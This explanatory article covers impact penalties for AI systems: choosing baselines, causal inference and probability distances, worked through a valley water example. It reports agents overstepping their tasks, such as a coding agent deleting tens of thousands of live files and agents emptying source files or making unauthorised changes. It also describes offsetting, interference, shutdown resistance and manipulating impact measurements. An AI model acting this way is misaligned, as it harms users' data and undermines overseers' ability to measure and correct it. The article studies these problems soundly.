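# Mathematical and statistical tools for measuring an intervention's impact against a counterfactual world

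## What an impact penalty is and what it leaves undefined

An impact penalty is a term in the objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lowers the system's score the more its activity changes the world. Computing the penalty requires comparing the world that contains this activity with a baseline, usually a hypothetical world in which the system never ran or did nothing. The proposal comes from AI safety research, but measuring how much difference one thing made is an old problem in statistics and the theory of causation.

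*The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched several ways to give a machine a numerical measure of its own impact. Armstrong asked whether anyone knew of "already developed mathematical or computational tools" that would make them rigorous.

Armstrong observed that if a very capable system pursues its goal without restraint, that goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. For example, if the system is about to cover the planet in paperclips, it hardly matters who the next American president will be. He then considered the opposite case. If a system has little impact, a forecaster can predict the future almost as well without knowing its goal, and the world looks much the same with or without the system.

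### Why anyone wants one

Simple goals go wrong when a powerful system takes them literally. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the examples of filtering spam from an account and curing one person's cancer. A weak system sorts messages and looks for useful compounds. A very powerful one could also stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer by killing the patient, and the goal as written rules out neither. (The paper grew out of the 2012 discussion; Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, presented it as a write-up of the various ideas.)

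The usual remedy is to add exceptions to the goal, such as not killing anyone, not imprisoning anyone and not reducing anyone's liberty. This list has to grow as the system's reach grows. An impact penalty would leave the goal crude and restrict the system's other effects. Armstrong hoped that this would give people time to correct errors and improve security before anyone had worked out how to give a machine good values.

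*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds two reasons to think the restriction might be easier to specify than the values. People who disagree completely about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large event. A designer can also err on the side of caution, since a system that overrates its impact becomes somewhat less useful but does no damage as a result. Both points are plausible, but the paper offers the first as a conjecture, without data on how closely people's judgements of impact agree.

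Software agents already produce small versions of the problem. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account of a coding agent that was rebuilding a test copy of a project. The copy contained 614 folder links to the live files, and the agent followed them while cleaning up, removing about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 of these were due for deletion anyway, so the side effect was the other 48,218. The account rests on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared, but it illustrates the subtraction that an impact measure has to perform.

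Controlled tests show the same gap between completing a task and leaving everything else intact. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 tasks, each with one automatic check for success and another for a particular kind of damage. One task asked for a script that adds the contents of a source file to another file and can be rerun without adding them twice. An agent met the requirement by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The researchers searched for wordings that had already led weaker agents to cause the damage and kept only those, so these figures don't estimate everyday risk.

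The figures are lower for ordinary office work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models worked through 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. The share was 4.1% on tasks with an unambiguous request. These tasks contained deliberate traps too, and an unauthorised change is not necessarily harmful.

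Both benchmarks specify in advance which changes count, one with a damage test and the other with a list of permitted changes. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, because an impact penalty has to work where nobody has specified which changes count.

### The objective

Armstrong and Levinstein write the system's overall objective as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how many points of task score one unit of impact costs. A badly chosen μ can leave the system either idle or dangerous.

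A plan can turn out in several ways, so the system compares plans by their expected values. To find a plan's expected value, it multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. A plan with a 90% chance of 1,000 points and a 10% chance of 900 has an expected value of 900 + 90 = 990.

The task score u has a ceiling, but the penalty R does not. In Armstrong's 2012 example, a machine earns one point per paperclip, up to a thousand. With μ = 100 and invented values for R, a plan that uses one factory makes 1,000 clips at R = 0.5 and scores 1,000 − 50 = 950. A plan that turns the whole region over to clip production makes ten million at R = 50 and scores 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000. Without the ceiling, the second plan would score 10,000,000 − 5,000 = 9,995,000, so the penalty would no longer keep it from beating the first.

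The ceiling also limits how much impact the system will accept. Suppose that doing nothing earns no points and incurs no penalty, so that U = 0. The system will then reject any plan with μR above 1,000, which at μ = 100 means any plan with R above 10. A commenter under Armstrong's post worked this out for a task score between 0 and 1, and concluded that R must reliably place disastrous plans above the cutoff while leaving at least one useful plan below it. This argument assumes that inaction incurs no penalty, which depends on the choice of baseline.

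Even with a ceiling, a machine that expects 990 clips from the modest plan could seize more machinery to make certain of the last ten, but it has little to gain. Raising the expected count from 990 to 999.9 adds 9.9 points, and at μ = 100 an additional 0.1 of impact subtracts 10. Armstrong relied on this in the discussion under his post, arguing that when the task is easy, taking over everything adds so little that even a small rise in the penalty outweighs it.

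All of this treats R as a number that somebody already has.

### A valley with two facts

Suppose a program manages the water in a valley by opening and closing gates. A month later, an inspector checks whether the river is low and whether a storm struck on a given day. The probability that the river is low is 0.20 with the program off and 0.30 with it on. The storm has probability 0.50 either way and is independent of the river's level.

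A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The river level and whether there is a storm are independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. For example, when the program is off, the probability of a low river and a storm is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The valley therefore has these two distributions.

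| Outcome after a month | Program off | Program on |
|---|---|---|
| River low, storm | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| River low, no storm | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| River not low, storm | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| River not low, no storm | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The figure 0.30 is the conditional probability P(low | on), the share of months with a low river among the months with the program on. In real records, this share could mislead because operators might switch the program on mainly in dry weather. In this example, we stipulate that the program causes the extra 0.10.

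If a low river costs a fishery 100,000 euros, the fishery's expected loss is 20,000 euros with the program off and 30,000 euros with it on.

The example does not specify why the river is low at the end of some months and not others. Upstream rain, evaporation and farmers' pumps all affect its level. A modeller who does not track these factors treats them together as random noise, which is variation from outside the model that the model describes only with probabilities.

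Running the gates for a month also takes many decisions, one after another. Researchers usually represent such a sequence as a Markov decision process, which consists of

- states, such as the levels of the reservoir and the river
- actions, such as opening a gate, closing it or doing nothing
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action
- rewards, the points the program collects on the way.

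"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Naiff and Goel use this framework with a do-nothing action. One possible baseline is then the sequence of states that follows when the program picks that action at every step.

### Why full detail defeats the measure

In 2012, Armstrong considered and rejected a definition of impact that compares the two worlds down to the last particle. The definition sums the absolute difference between P(w | on) and P(w | off) over all possible worlds w.

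Every complete world either contains the running program or does not. The worlds that contain it have probability zero when the program is off, so their differences add up to 1. The differences for the other worlds also add up to 1, because those worlds have probability zero when the program is on. The total is 2, the largest value the sum can take, whether the program opens one gate or floods the valley. Since every plan gets the same penalty of 2μ, the program picks the plan it would have picked with no penalty.

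Leaving the program itself out of the description does not rescue a count of displaced particles. Armstrong's illustration was a plant in his back garden. Had it been of another species, he wrote, the atoms of the sun would have had different positions within eight minutes. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the approach, since everything a system does or leaves undone has some physical effect. The effects that concern them are the important ones. It matters little whether the atoms of the American president sit slightly further to the left, and a great deal whether the machine eliminates everybody. Physics supplies no line between the two. (Whether a displaced atom also changes the probability of a hurricane is a separate matter, to do with chaotic systems.)

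One way to avoid this problem is coarse-graining, which groups detailed worlds into cells and treats all the members of a cell as equivalent. Each row of the table above is such a cell. It covers an enormous number of worlds that differ in their atoms but have the same outcomes for the river and the storm, and the program now changes each probability by 0.05 instead of by the maximum. Armstrong also suggested comparing the overall shapes of the two distributions without matching worlds. Two further proposals were to check whether the fact that the machine ran reveals more about the future than other facts do, and whether it changes which other facts are worth knowing. He left open whether any of these proposals would still work once formalized, and whether they would capture enough of what people mean by low impact.

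### The choices behind a single number

A commenter under the 2012 post described a case in which "difference" has an obvious meaning. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules. In the commenter's example, a program controls a patch of 5 by 5 squares, and its impact is the number of squares that differ between a run with the program and a run without it. The case works because the set-up provides everything a measure needs: a rerun to compare with, a finite list of squares, a rule for counting, and an exact simulation of both futures. Armstrong replied that even here the count might be too chaotic to be of much practical use.

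For real-world settings, Naiff and Goel divide the problem into a baseline, an impact measure and a world model, which is the system's own means of prediction. Their impact measure combines two decisions: which variables to record and how to turn the differences into one number. It helps to separate these because mathematics has many standard distances but no standard list of which variables matter. Choosing the baseline, the world model and how people use the resulting number brings the total to five decisions.

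The first thing to define is the comparison world. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects often uses a scenario in which the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the system never starts because a noisy wire happened to block the start signal. In the valley example, comparing the outcome with the world where the program is off gives an effect on the river of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Comparing it with the river on the first day, when it was not low, would give 0.30 and would attribute to the program low water that would have occurred in many months anyway.

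The result depends just as much on which variables are recorded. An inspector who records only storms finds no impact, but one who records whether the program is drawing electricity finds the largest impact possible, because the answer is certainly yes in one world and certainly no in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the machine's own power consumption for this reason, although they would allow a whole region's consumption if the machine's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

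Even with the world and the variables fixed, the impact in the table could be measured in several ways. It could be the largest change in any row (0.05), the sum of the four changes (0.20), or the change in the probability of a low river (0.10). Each is a valid measure, but a μ chosen for one would be wrong for the others.

The measured impact also depends on who estimates the probabilities. A forecaster who knows that the snow upstream is deep might put both river figures near zero and find hardly any impact, while one who knows that the snow is thin might find more than 0.10. A penalty inside an agent relies on the agent's own forecasts for both the baseline and the outcome. Naiff and Goel point out that these forecasts will always be imperfect, and that the agent has an incentive to adjust its model until its plans appear harmless. They found little research on either problem.

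Finally, somebody has to decide how to use the number. An auditor can report that the program raised the chance of a low river by 0.10 and leave the judgement to the valley's residents. An operator can set a limit and switch the program off above it. Under U = u − μR, the program itself weighs the number against its task. If irrigation is worth one point and R = 0.10, the program runs at μ = 5, for a net score of 0.5, and stays off at μ = 20, where running would score −1. The program gains from a lower R only in this last arrangement, and diverting water past the inspector's gauge would also lower R.

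## Defining the world without the intervention

The valley example assumed that the probability of a low river was 0.20 with the program off and 0.30 with it on. Someone who has only the gate records must infer these probabilities, and the estimated effect can be much larger than the real one or even in the opposite direction. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies this problem, exactly defines what would happen with and without an intervention. The designer of an impact penalty still has to choose among several possible worlds without the intervention.

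### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorted questions about causes into three levels:

- association: how often is the river low in the months when the program runs?
- intervention: how often would the river be low if somebody switched the program on every month?
- counterfactual: the program ran last month and the river is low, so would it be low if the program had stayed off?

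A structural causal model gives each of these questions an exact meaning. It has background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the full definitions.

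Suppose half of all months in the valley are dry and operators run the program mostly when farmers need water. They switch it on in 80% of dry months and 20% of wet ones. The river ends the month low if a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold that depends on the weather and the program.

| Threshold for a low river | Program off | Program on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry month | 0.35 | 0.45 |
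| Wet month | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An analyst who reads the records sees that 80% of the months with the program on are dry. The share of those months with a low river is therefore

P(low | on) = 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39.

Only 20% of the months with the program off are dry, so P(low | off) = 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11. The program appears to raise the chance of a low river by 0.28.

An intervention changes the model itself. The notation do(on) means deleting the equation that describes the operators' habits, setting the program to "on" and leaving everything else alone. The weather no longer has any bearing on whether the program runs, so half the months are dry:

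P(low | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.30.

The same calculation for do(off) gives 0.20, so the effect is 0.10, as in the original example. The other 0.18 of the difference in the records comes from the weather, which is a confounder because it affects both whether the program runs and whether the river is low.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet 25% of the population would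 survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did.

Statisticians often express the same ideas as potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome that one unit, such as a patient or a month in the valley, would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is its outcome without the treatment. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is easier to estimate. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance apart from the treatment, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

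An intervention's average effect can be zero even when its effect in an individual case is large. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe someone who could win $10,000 by predicting a coin flip but guesses heads and loses. Guessing tails would have won the money on that flip, even though it is no better than guessing heads as a policy.

Potential outcomes also depend on an assumption, called consistency, that a unit that gets the treatment has the outcome Y(1). This only makes sense if "the treatment" refers to one thing. Wang and colleagues mention obesity as a standard example of an ill-defined treatment in studies of heart disease. "The AI system is off" is also ill-defined. It could mean that nobody built the system, that its start signal failed, or that it is running and doing nothing. Each version can lead to a different world, and much of the trouble with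 baselines is choosing among them.

### What a lower level leaves open about a higher one

Records alone cannot show that a program has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which each patient has two hidden coins. Patients take a treatment exactly when their two coins match. They recover if the first coin shows 1, and the treatment also cures anyone whose first coin shows 0 and second shows 1. Those patients never take the treatment of their own accord, because their coins don't match. In the records, treated and untreated patients therefore recover equally often, as they would if the treatment did nothing. But if a doctor treated everybody, recovery would rise from one half to three quarters.

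The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, generalises the example. If someone draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that complete knowledge of one level settles every question at the next. Formally, the exceptions form a set of measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of models.

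For any model, the proof constructs another that generates identical records but responds differently to some intervention. For almost any model, it also constructs one that gives identical results in every experiment but different answers to some counterfactual question. To build this second model, one swaps two values of a potential outcome with a small probability, which changes how outcomes are paired but keeps the totals the same. One exception is a model in which a fair coin determines X and Y copies X, because experiments then settle all the counterfactuals.

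In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a different notion of size. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

Despite both results, an analyst can still draw causal inferences by combining records with assumptions about the causal structure. In the valley, it would be enough to know that the weather is the only common cause of whether the program runs and how high the river is. The analyst could then compare months with the same weather and average the results, which gives 0.10. The theorem implies that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the records.

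Similarly, experiments can't always answer questions at the top level. In the valley model, the program can only add to the months with a low river. If it runs every month, 30 months in 100 have a low river, and 20 of those would have had one anyway, so the chance that the program made the difference in any given low month is one third. Now suppose that, with the program on, the river is low when u lies above 1 minus the threshold instead of below the threshold. Every probability in the table stays the same, but no value of u now gives a low river both with and without the program. The program therefore made the difference in every low month that occurs while it runs. No experiment on the valley could distinguish these two models, although experiments can put bounds on the chance that the program made the difference.

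The level of causal reasoning a penalty needs depends on when somebody computes it. An agent that compares plans in advance needs the probabilities under do(on) and do(off). An inspector who wants to know afterwards whether the program drained the river needs a counterfactual. Naiff and Goel likewise distinguish causal reasoning about future events from counterfactual reasoning about past ones. According to a short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering a question like the inspector's requires structural equations, or at least some knowledge of their properties.

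### A start signal that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the system's start-up signal through a noisy wire, which makes the start-up a tiny randomised experiment. The noise could come from an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it does not. The penalty compares the probability distribution of worlds given X with the distribution given ¬X.

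These are ordinary conditional probabilities, which belong to the level of association, so confounding could in principle distort them. The random wire prevents this. Let Y(1) be the state of the world if the signal arrives. Then

P(Y = y | X) = P(Y(1) = y | X) = P(Y(1) = y) = P(Y = y | do(X)).

The first equality holds by consistency. The second holds because the noise in the gas is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, so the signal's arrival is independent of Y(1). The last is the definition of an intervention. The same steps work for ¬X.

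Suppose that operators in the valley still start the program mostly in dry months and that the wire blocks one signal in a thousand. Of the months in which they send a signal, 80% are dry, whether or not it arrives. The river is low in 39% of the months when the signal arrives and in 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 29% of the months when the wire blocks it. The difference, 0.10, is the true effect. If the analyst also counted the months when nobody sent a signal, the estimate would return to almost 0.28. The same would happen if the gas failed mainly in wet weather, and often enough to account for most of the months with the program off.

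Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a designer who cares about what X causes, rather than what X is evidence for, might prefer a counterfactual definition. If the wire is properly random, both definitions give the same probabilities, which is a good reason to include the wire even in a system that reasons with do(X).

The designers also want the signal to arrive almost every time, because they built the system to use it. This doesn't change the definition, since a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, but it does mean there will be little data on ¬X. With one attempt a month and one failure in a thousand attempts, a failure would occur about once every 83 years on average. The agent therefore has to use a model to predict what the world would be like given ¬X.

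That prediction must include what people would do after a failed start. In another footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people would probably doubt their estimate of the failure rate and try again. Suppose the valley's operators have a 90% chance of starting the program the next morning, and a day's delay doesn't affect the river. In the averaged example, the chance of a low river given ¬X is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.29. The measured effect falls from 0.10 to 0.01 because the program now usually runs in the baseline too. Armstrong and Levinstein point to techniques that might make an agent disregard later attempts, but leave the details to other work.

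The agent must also identify X, an event in a particular wire, in its model of the world and keep track of it as the model changes. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry about the component that estimates the agent's probabilities. If the penalty refers to this component as "that box over there", someone or something can alter the box. A label that refers to "that wire over there" is open to the same manipulation. Even a correct label covers only one way of activating the program, so a copy started another way would still run in the baseline.

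A baseline that removes one system at a time can mismeasure impact when there are several systems. Suppose two programs each draw enough water to empty a reservoir. If either were removed, the other would still empty it, so each is assigned an impact of zero. If it takes both to empty the reservoir, each is assigned the whole loss, and the two impacts add up to twice the damage. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact systems could jointly have a large impact. They propose making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, a remedy they call a patch.

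The Shapley value, from game theory, is a tidier way to divide the loss. It averages the difference each party makes over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. In both reservoir cases, each program gets half the loss. However, the calculation requires a prediction for every combination of parties present and absent, which is four worlds for two programs and about a million for twenty.

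### Baselines for an agent that acts repeatedly

Most later work replaces the system that never starts with one that runs but does nothing. This is easier to simulate, though Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that it is a slightly different world, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. (Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sealing the system in a box for this reason, so that nobody outside could see whether it was active.)

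Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the standard formulation. At each step, the agent's reward is

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and d measures how far the new state lies from a baseline state s′. The factor β does the same job as μ. If I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵏ(s) is the state after k such steps, the main baselines are these.

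| Baseline | State for comparison with the actual state sₜ |
|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ |
| Inaction from the start | Iᵗ(s₀) |
| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Iᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁), compared with Iᵏ(sₜ), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on |

Where chance plays a part, each entry is a probability distribution over states.

Using the starting state as the baseline requires no prediction, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nobody can bring it back, and the agent is penalized for the difference from the starting state. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Preserving the starting state by stopping other people from changing it is called interference.

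Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes the incentive to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer also eats it in the baseline. But it creates a different incentive when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another of their examples, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is penalized as long as the actual vase stays whole, which gives it an incentive to break the vase after collecting the reward.

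Suppose the reward is 1 point, the penalty is 0.1 for each step in which the vase is broken in only one of the two worlds, actual or baseline, and five steps remain after it breaks in the baseline. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it safe ends with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. An agent that collects the reward and then puts the vase back, so that it breaks one step late, ends with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Researchers call this second behavior offsetting. In simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with these baselines showed both faults.

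Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, in the step that earns the reward. The next comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe, so putting it back in danger would not cancel the earlier penalty.

However, this baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. In the step when the agent acts, the vase is intact in both the actual world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the agent receives no penalty.

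Rollouts correct this by simulating what follows each action. The agent predicts how the world would develop if it did nothing more, and compares this with how the world would have developed if it had not taken the action either. The vase breaks in one simulation and survives in the other. Comparing the simulations at a single later step takes less computation but misses any effects after that step, so Krakovna and colleagues sum the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

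Rollouts create a new problem because some offsetting is desirable. In an example discussed by Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it does so. Closing the door does not cancel this penalty. If the measure d counts changes in either direction, closing it adds a second penalty, because the vase survives if the agent closes the door and breaks if the agent does nothing. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset.

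Lindner and colleagues propose that undoing an effect is welcome when the effect is a means to the task, like an open door, but not when it is the point of the task, like a rescued vase. The distinction is sensible, but a designer would have to tell the agent which effects are means and which are goals. They also examine a proposal to use inaction from the start as the baseline and reward the agent for every step in which the task remains complete. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. They object that the continuing reward might outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no point of completion, and that the reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

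As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent could choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with inaction over the same period. The agent would still have a reason to close the door, but no reason to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing old changes can do serious harm, since other people may have built on them. The length of the period determines which delayed effects the agent ignores.

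### When doing nothing is harmful

All the inaction baselines assume that an agent can safely stop acting. This is true of a cleaning robot but not of a car approaching a bend, an example Naiff and Goel use against stepwise inaction. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection with a car on a highway. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because if the system takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state.

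How the baseline affects the penalty depends on how the penalty measures differences. In one example, the baseline is a driver letting go of the wheel at a bend and crashing. If every difference from the baseline counts, steering safely round the bend is a large impact. If only losses count, scraping a parked car is treated as harmless, because the driver's car ends up in worse condition in the baseline. Rollouts, which simulate what happens if the driver does nothing further, can hide the effect of an action. A driver who swerves and then lets go of the wheel also crashes, so the comparison may show little about whether the swerve was dangerous.

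One fix is to replace "do nothing" with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside. Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

### Whether a baseline can be free of values

Choosing a safe policy requires a value judgment about what counts as safe, which an impact penalty would ideally avoid. The start signal comes closest to avoiding such judgments, because whether a signal crossed a wire is a physical fact. But the world without the signal still has to include some response to its absence. If a driverless car fails to start, its passenger might take a bus or drive while tired. The same accident rate for the car could count as a harm compared with taking the bus and as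 an improvement compared with driving tired. One can try to predict the passenger's choice without making a value judgment, but deciding that the likely choice is the right standard for the car requires one.

Other people's reactions to the agent are also difficult to account for. Suppose an agent moves a vase to another table and a visitor then decides to break it. Compared with a world without the agent, the breakage is part of the agent's impact, so the agent has a reason to restrict what visitors can do. A designer could exempt damage that results from other people's decisions, but the agent could then avoid the penalty by persuading or threatening people into doing the damage for it. A rule that prevents both problems has to separate manipulation from ordinary influence, and nobody has shown how to do this without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

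One response is to settle the question in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a form of insurance in which an agent pays a toll for each action with outside consequences. A contract assigns every such action a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same intent. For "send email" it is "save draft", and for "pay invoice" it is "draft payment for approval". The toll is

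c(a) = ρ(loss under do(a)) − ρ(loss under do(default)),

where ρ is a measure of risk and the agent follows the same policy afterwards in both cases. If the result is negative, the agent pays nothing.

The simplest choice for ρ is the expected loss. Suppose that paying an invoice at once carries a 2% risk of sending 10,000 euros to a fraudster, and that a draft awaiting approval carries a 0.1% risk. The toll is 200 − 10 = 190 euros. If the contract's default were instead to pay after a day's delay, with a 0.5% risk, the toll would be 200 − 50 = 150 euros. An operator who could pick the default afterwards would pick a risky one to lower the toll, so Chen requires the contract to fix it beforehand. Chen also notes that the toll is undefined until the parties have fixed the default, the later policy, the risk measure, the boundaries of the insurance and the admissible models of the environment.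 Fixing these terms stops the operator from manipulating the comparison, but the parties still rely on their own values to decide which losses count and which actions are safe.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, takes the opposite approach and uses values explicitly. It adds a separate set of transition probabilities for the world in which nobody deploys the agent, so it doesn't need a "do nothing" action. The baseline value is the expected score of that world according to the designer's true preferences. Any agent that scores lower is detrimental. Because this includes a robot that knocks over a vase, the paper adds a second reference point, the orthogonal value, to measure how bad the result is. This is the expected score of a sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences, such as one in which every state is picked at random from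 all possible states. Formally, the sequence must be independent of the preferences and follow the distribution with the shortest description in a chosen programming language.

The degree of catastrophe depends on where the agent's performance lies between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. If these are 100 and 10, an agent that lowers the score to 99.9 has removed about 0.1% of the difference, and one that lowers it to 28 has removed 80%.

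The world without the agent is an attractive baseline because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted them to conditions such as the amount of oxygen in the air. A large change in an arbitrary direction is therefore likely to be for the worse. This argument for caution doesn't require a full account of what people value, but it is weaker where present conditions are bad. Quantifying the argument is harder because, although a random sequence of states can be generated without knowing the designer's preferences, scoring it requires the complete reward function. An impact penalty is useful mainly when nobody can write that function down.

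## Distances between probability distributions

After choosing a baseline, the designer of an impact penalty needs a single number for the difference between two probability distributions. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of the many available measures and shows by example that two distributions can be close by one measure and far apart by another. The choice of measure therefore determines which of the agent's changes the penalty penalizes most heavily.

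### Six measures of the same change

Let P be the distribution of outcomes with the program on and Q the distribution with it off, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of outcome x under P and Q. In the valley, the river is low with probability 0.30 under P and 0.20 under Q. We leave out the storm for now.

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

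TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The sum runs over all outcomes. The factor ½ corrects for double counting, because other outcomes lose whatever probability one outcome gains. In the valley, TV = ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

This number can be read as a measure of how easily someone could detect the program. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the program runs, and an inspector has to guess the result from the state of the river. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove a theorem which implies that the best guessing rule is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 55% here. Total variation also limits how much the program can change an expected loss. If a loss always lies between 0 and 100,000 euros, its expected value can change by at most 100,000 × TV, or 10,000 euros in the valley, which is exactly the fishery's extra loss.

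The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

For the valley, this is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.80) = 0.1216 − 0.0935, or about 0.028 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence measures how fast evidence builds up. If the program runs every month and the months are independent, each look at the river adds an average of 0.028 to the log odds that the program is on. Starting from even odds, the average log odds reach ln 20, equivalent to odds of 20 to 1, after about 106 months. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q‖P) is about 0.026 nats.

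The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √( Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² ).

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.10 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.32, while raising one from 0.45 to 0.55 gives 0.10. Total variation is 0.10 in both cases.

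These four measures depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, because it is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the outcomes "low" and "not low" are river levels one metre apart. Turning Q into P means moving 0.10 of the probability by one metre, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 metres. If the levels were two metres apart, it would be 0.20 metres.

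The maximum mean discrepancy replaces distances with a similarity score k(x, y), known as a kernel. With x and x′ drawn independently from P, and y and y′ from Q,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E means the expected value. The result is large when outcomes from the same world resemble each other more than outcomes from different worlds do. With a kernel that scores 1 if two months have the same river state and 0 otherwise, MMD² = 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02, so MMD is about 0.14.

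| Measure | Value for the river | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler, on to off | 0.028 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0067 | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| Hellinger | 0.116 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Wasserstein, one-metre drop | 0.10 m | 1 m |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, same-state kernel | 0.14 | √2, about 1.41 |

Authors also scale these measures differently. Some define total variation as twice the value used here, and Polyanskiy and Wu leave out the two factors of 1/2 in the Jensen-Shannon formula. The weight μ has to match the definition used.

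Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats, so a designer who keeps KL below 0.02 nats also keeps total variation below 0.10. A small total variation does not limit KL, which can still be infinite.

### When only one world contains the program

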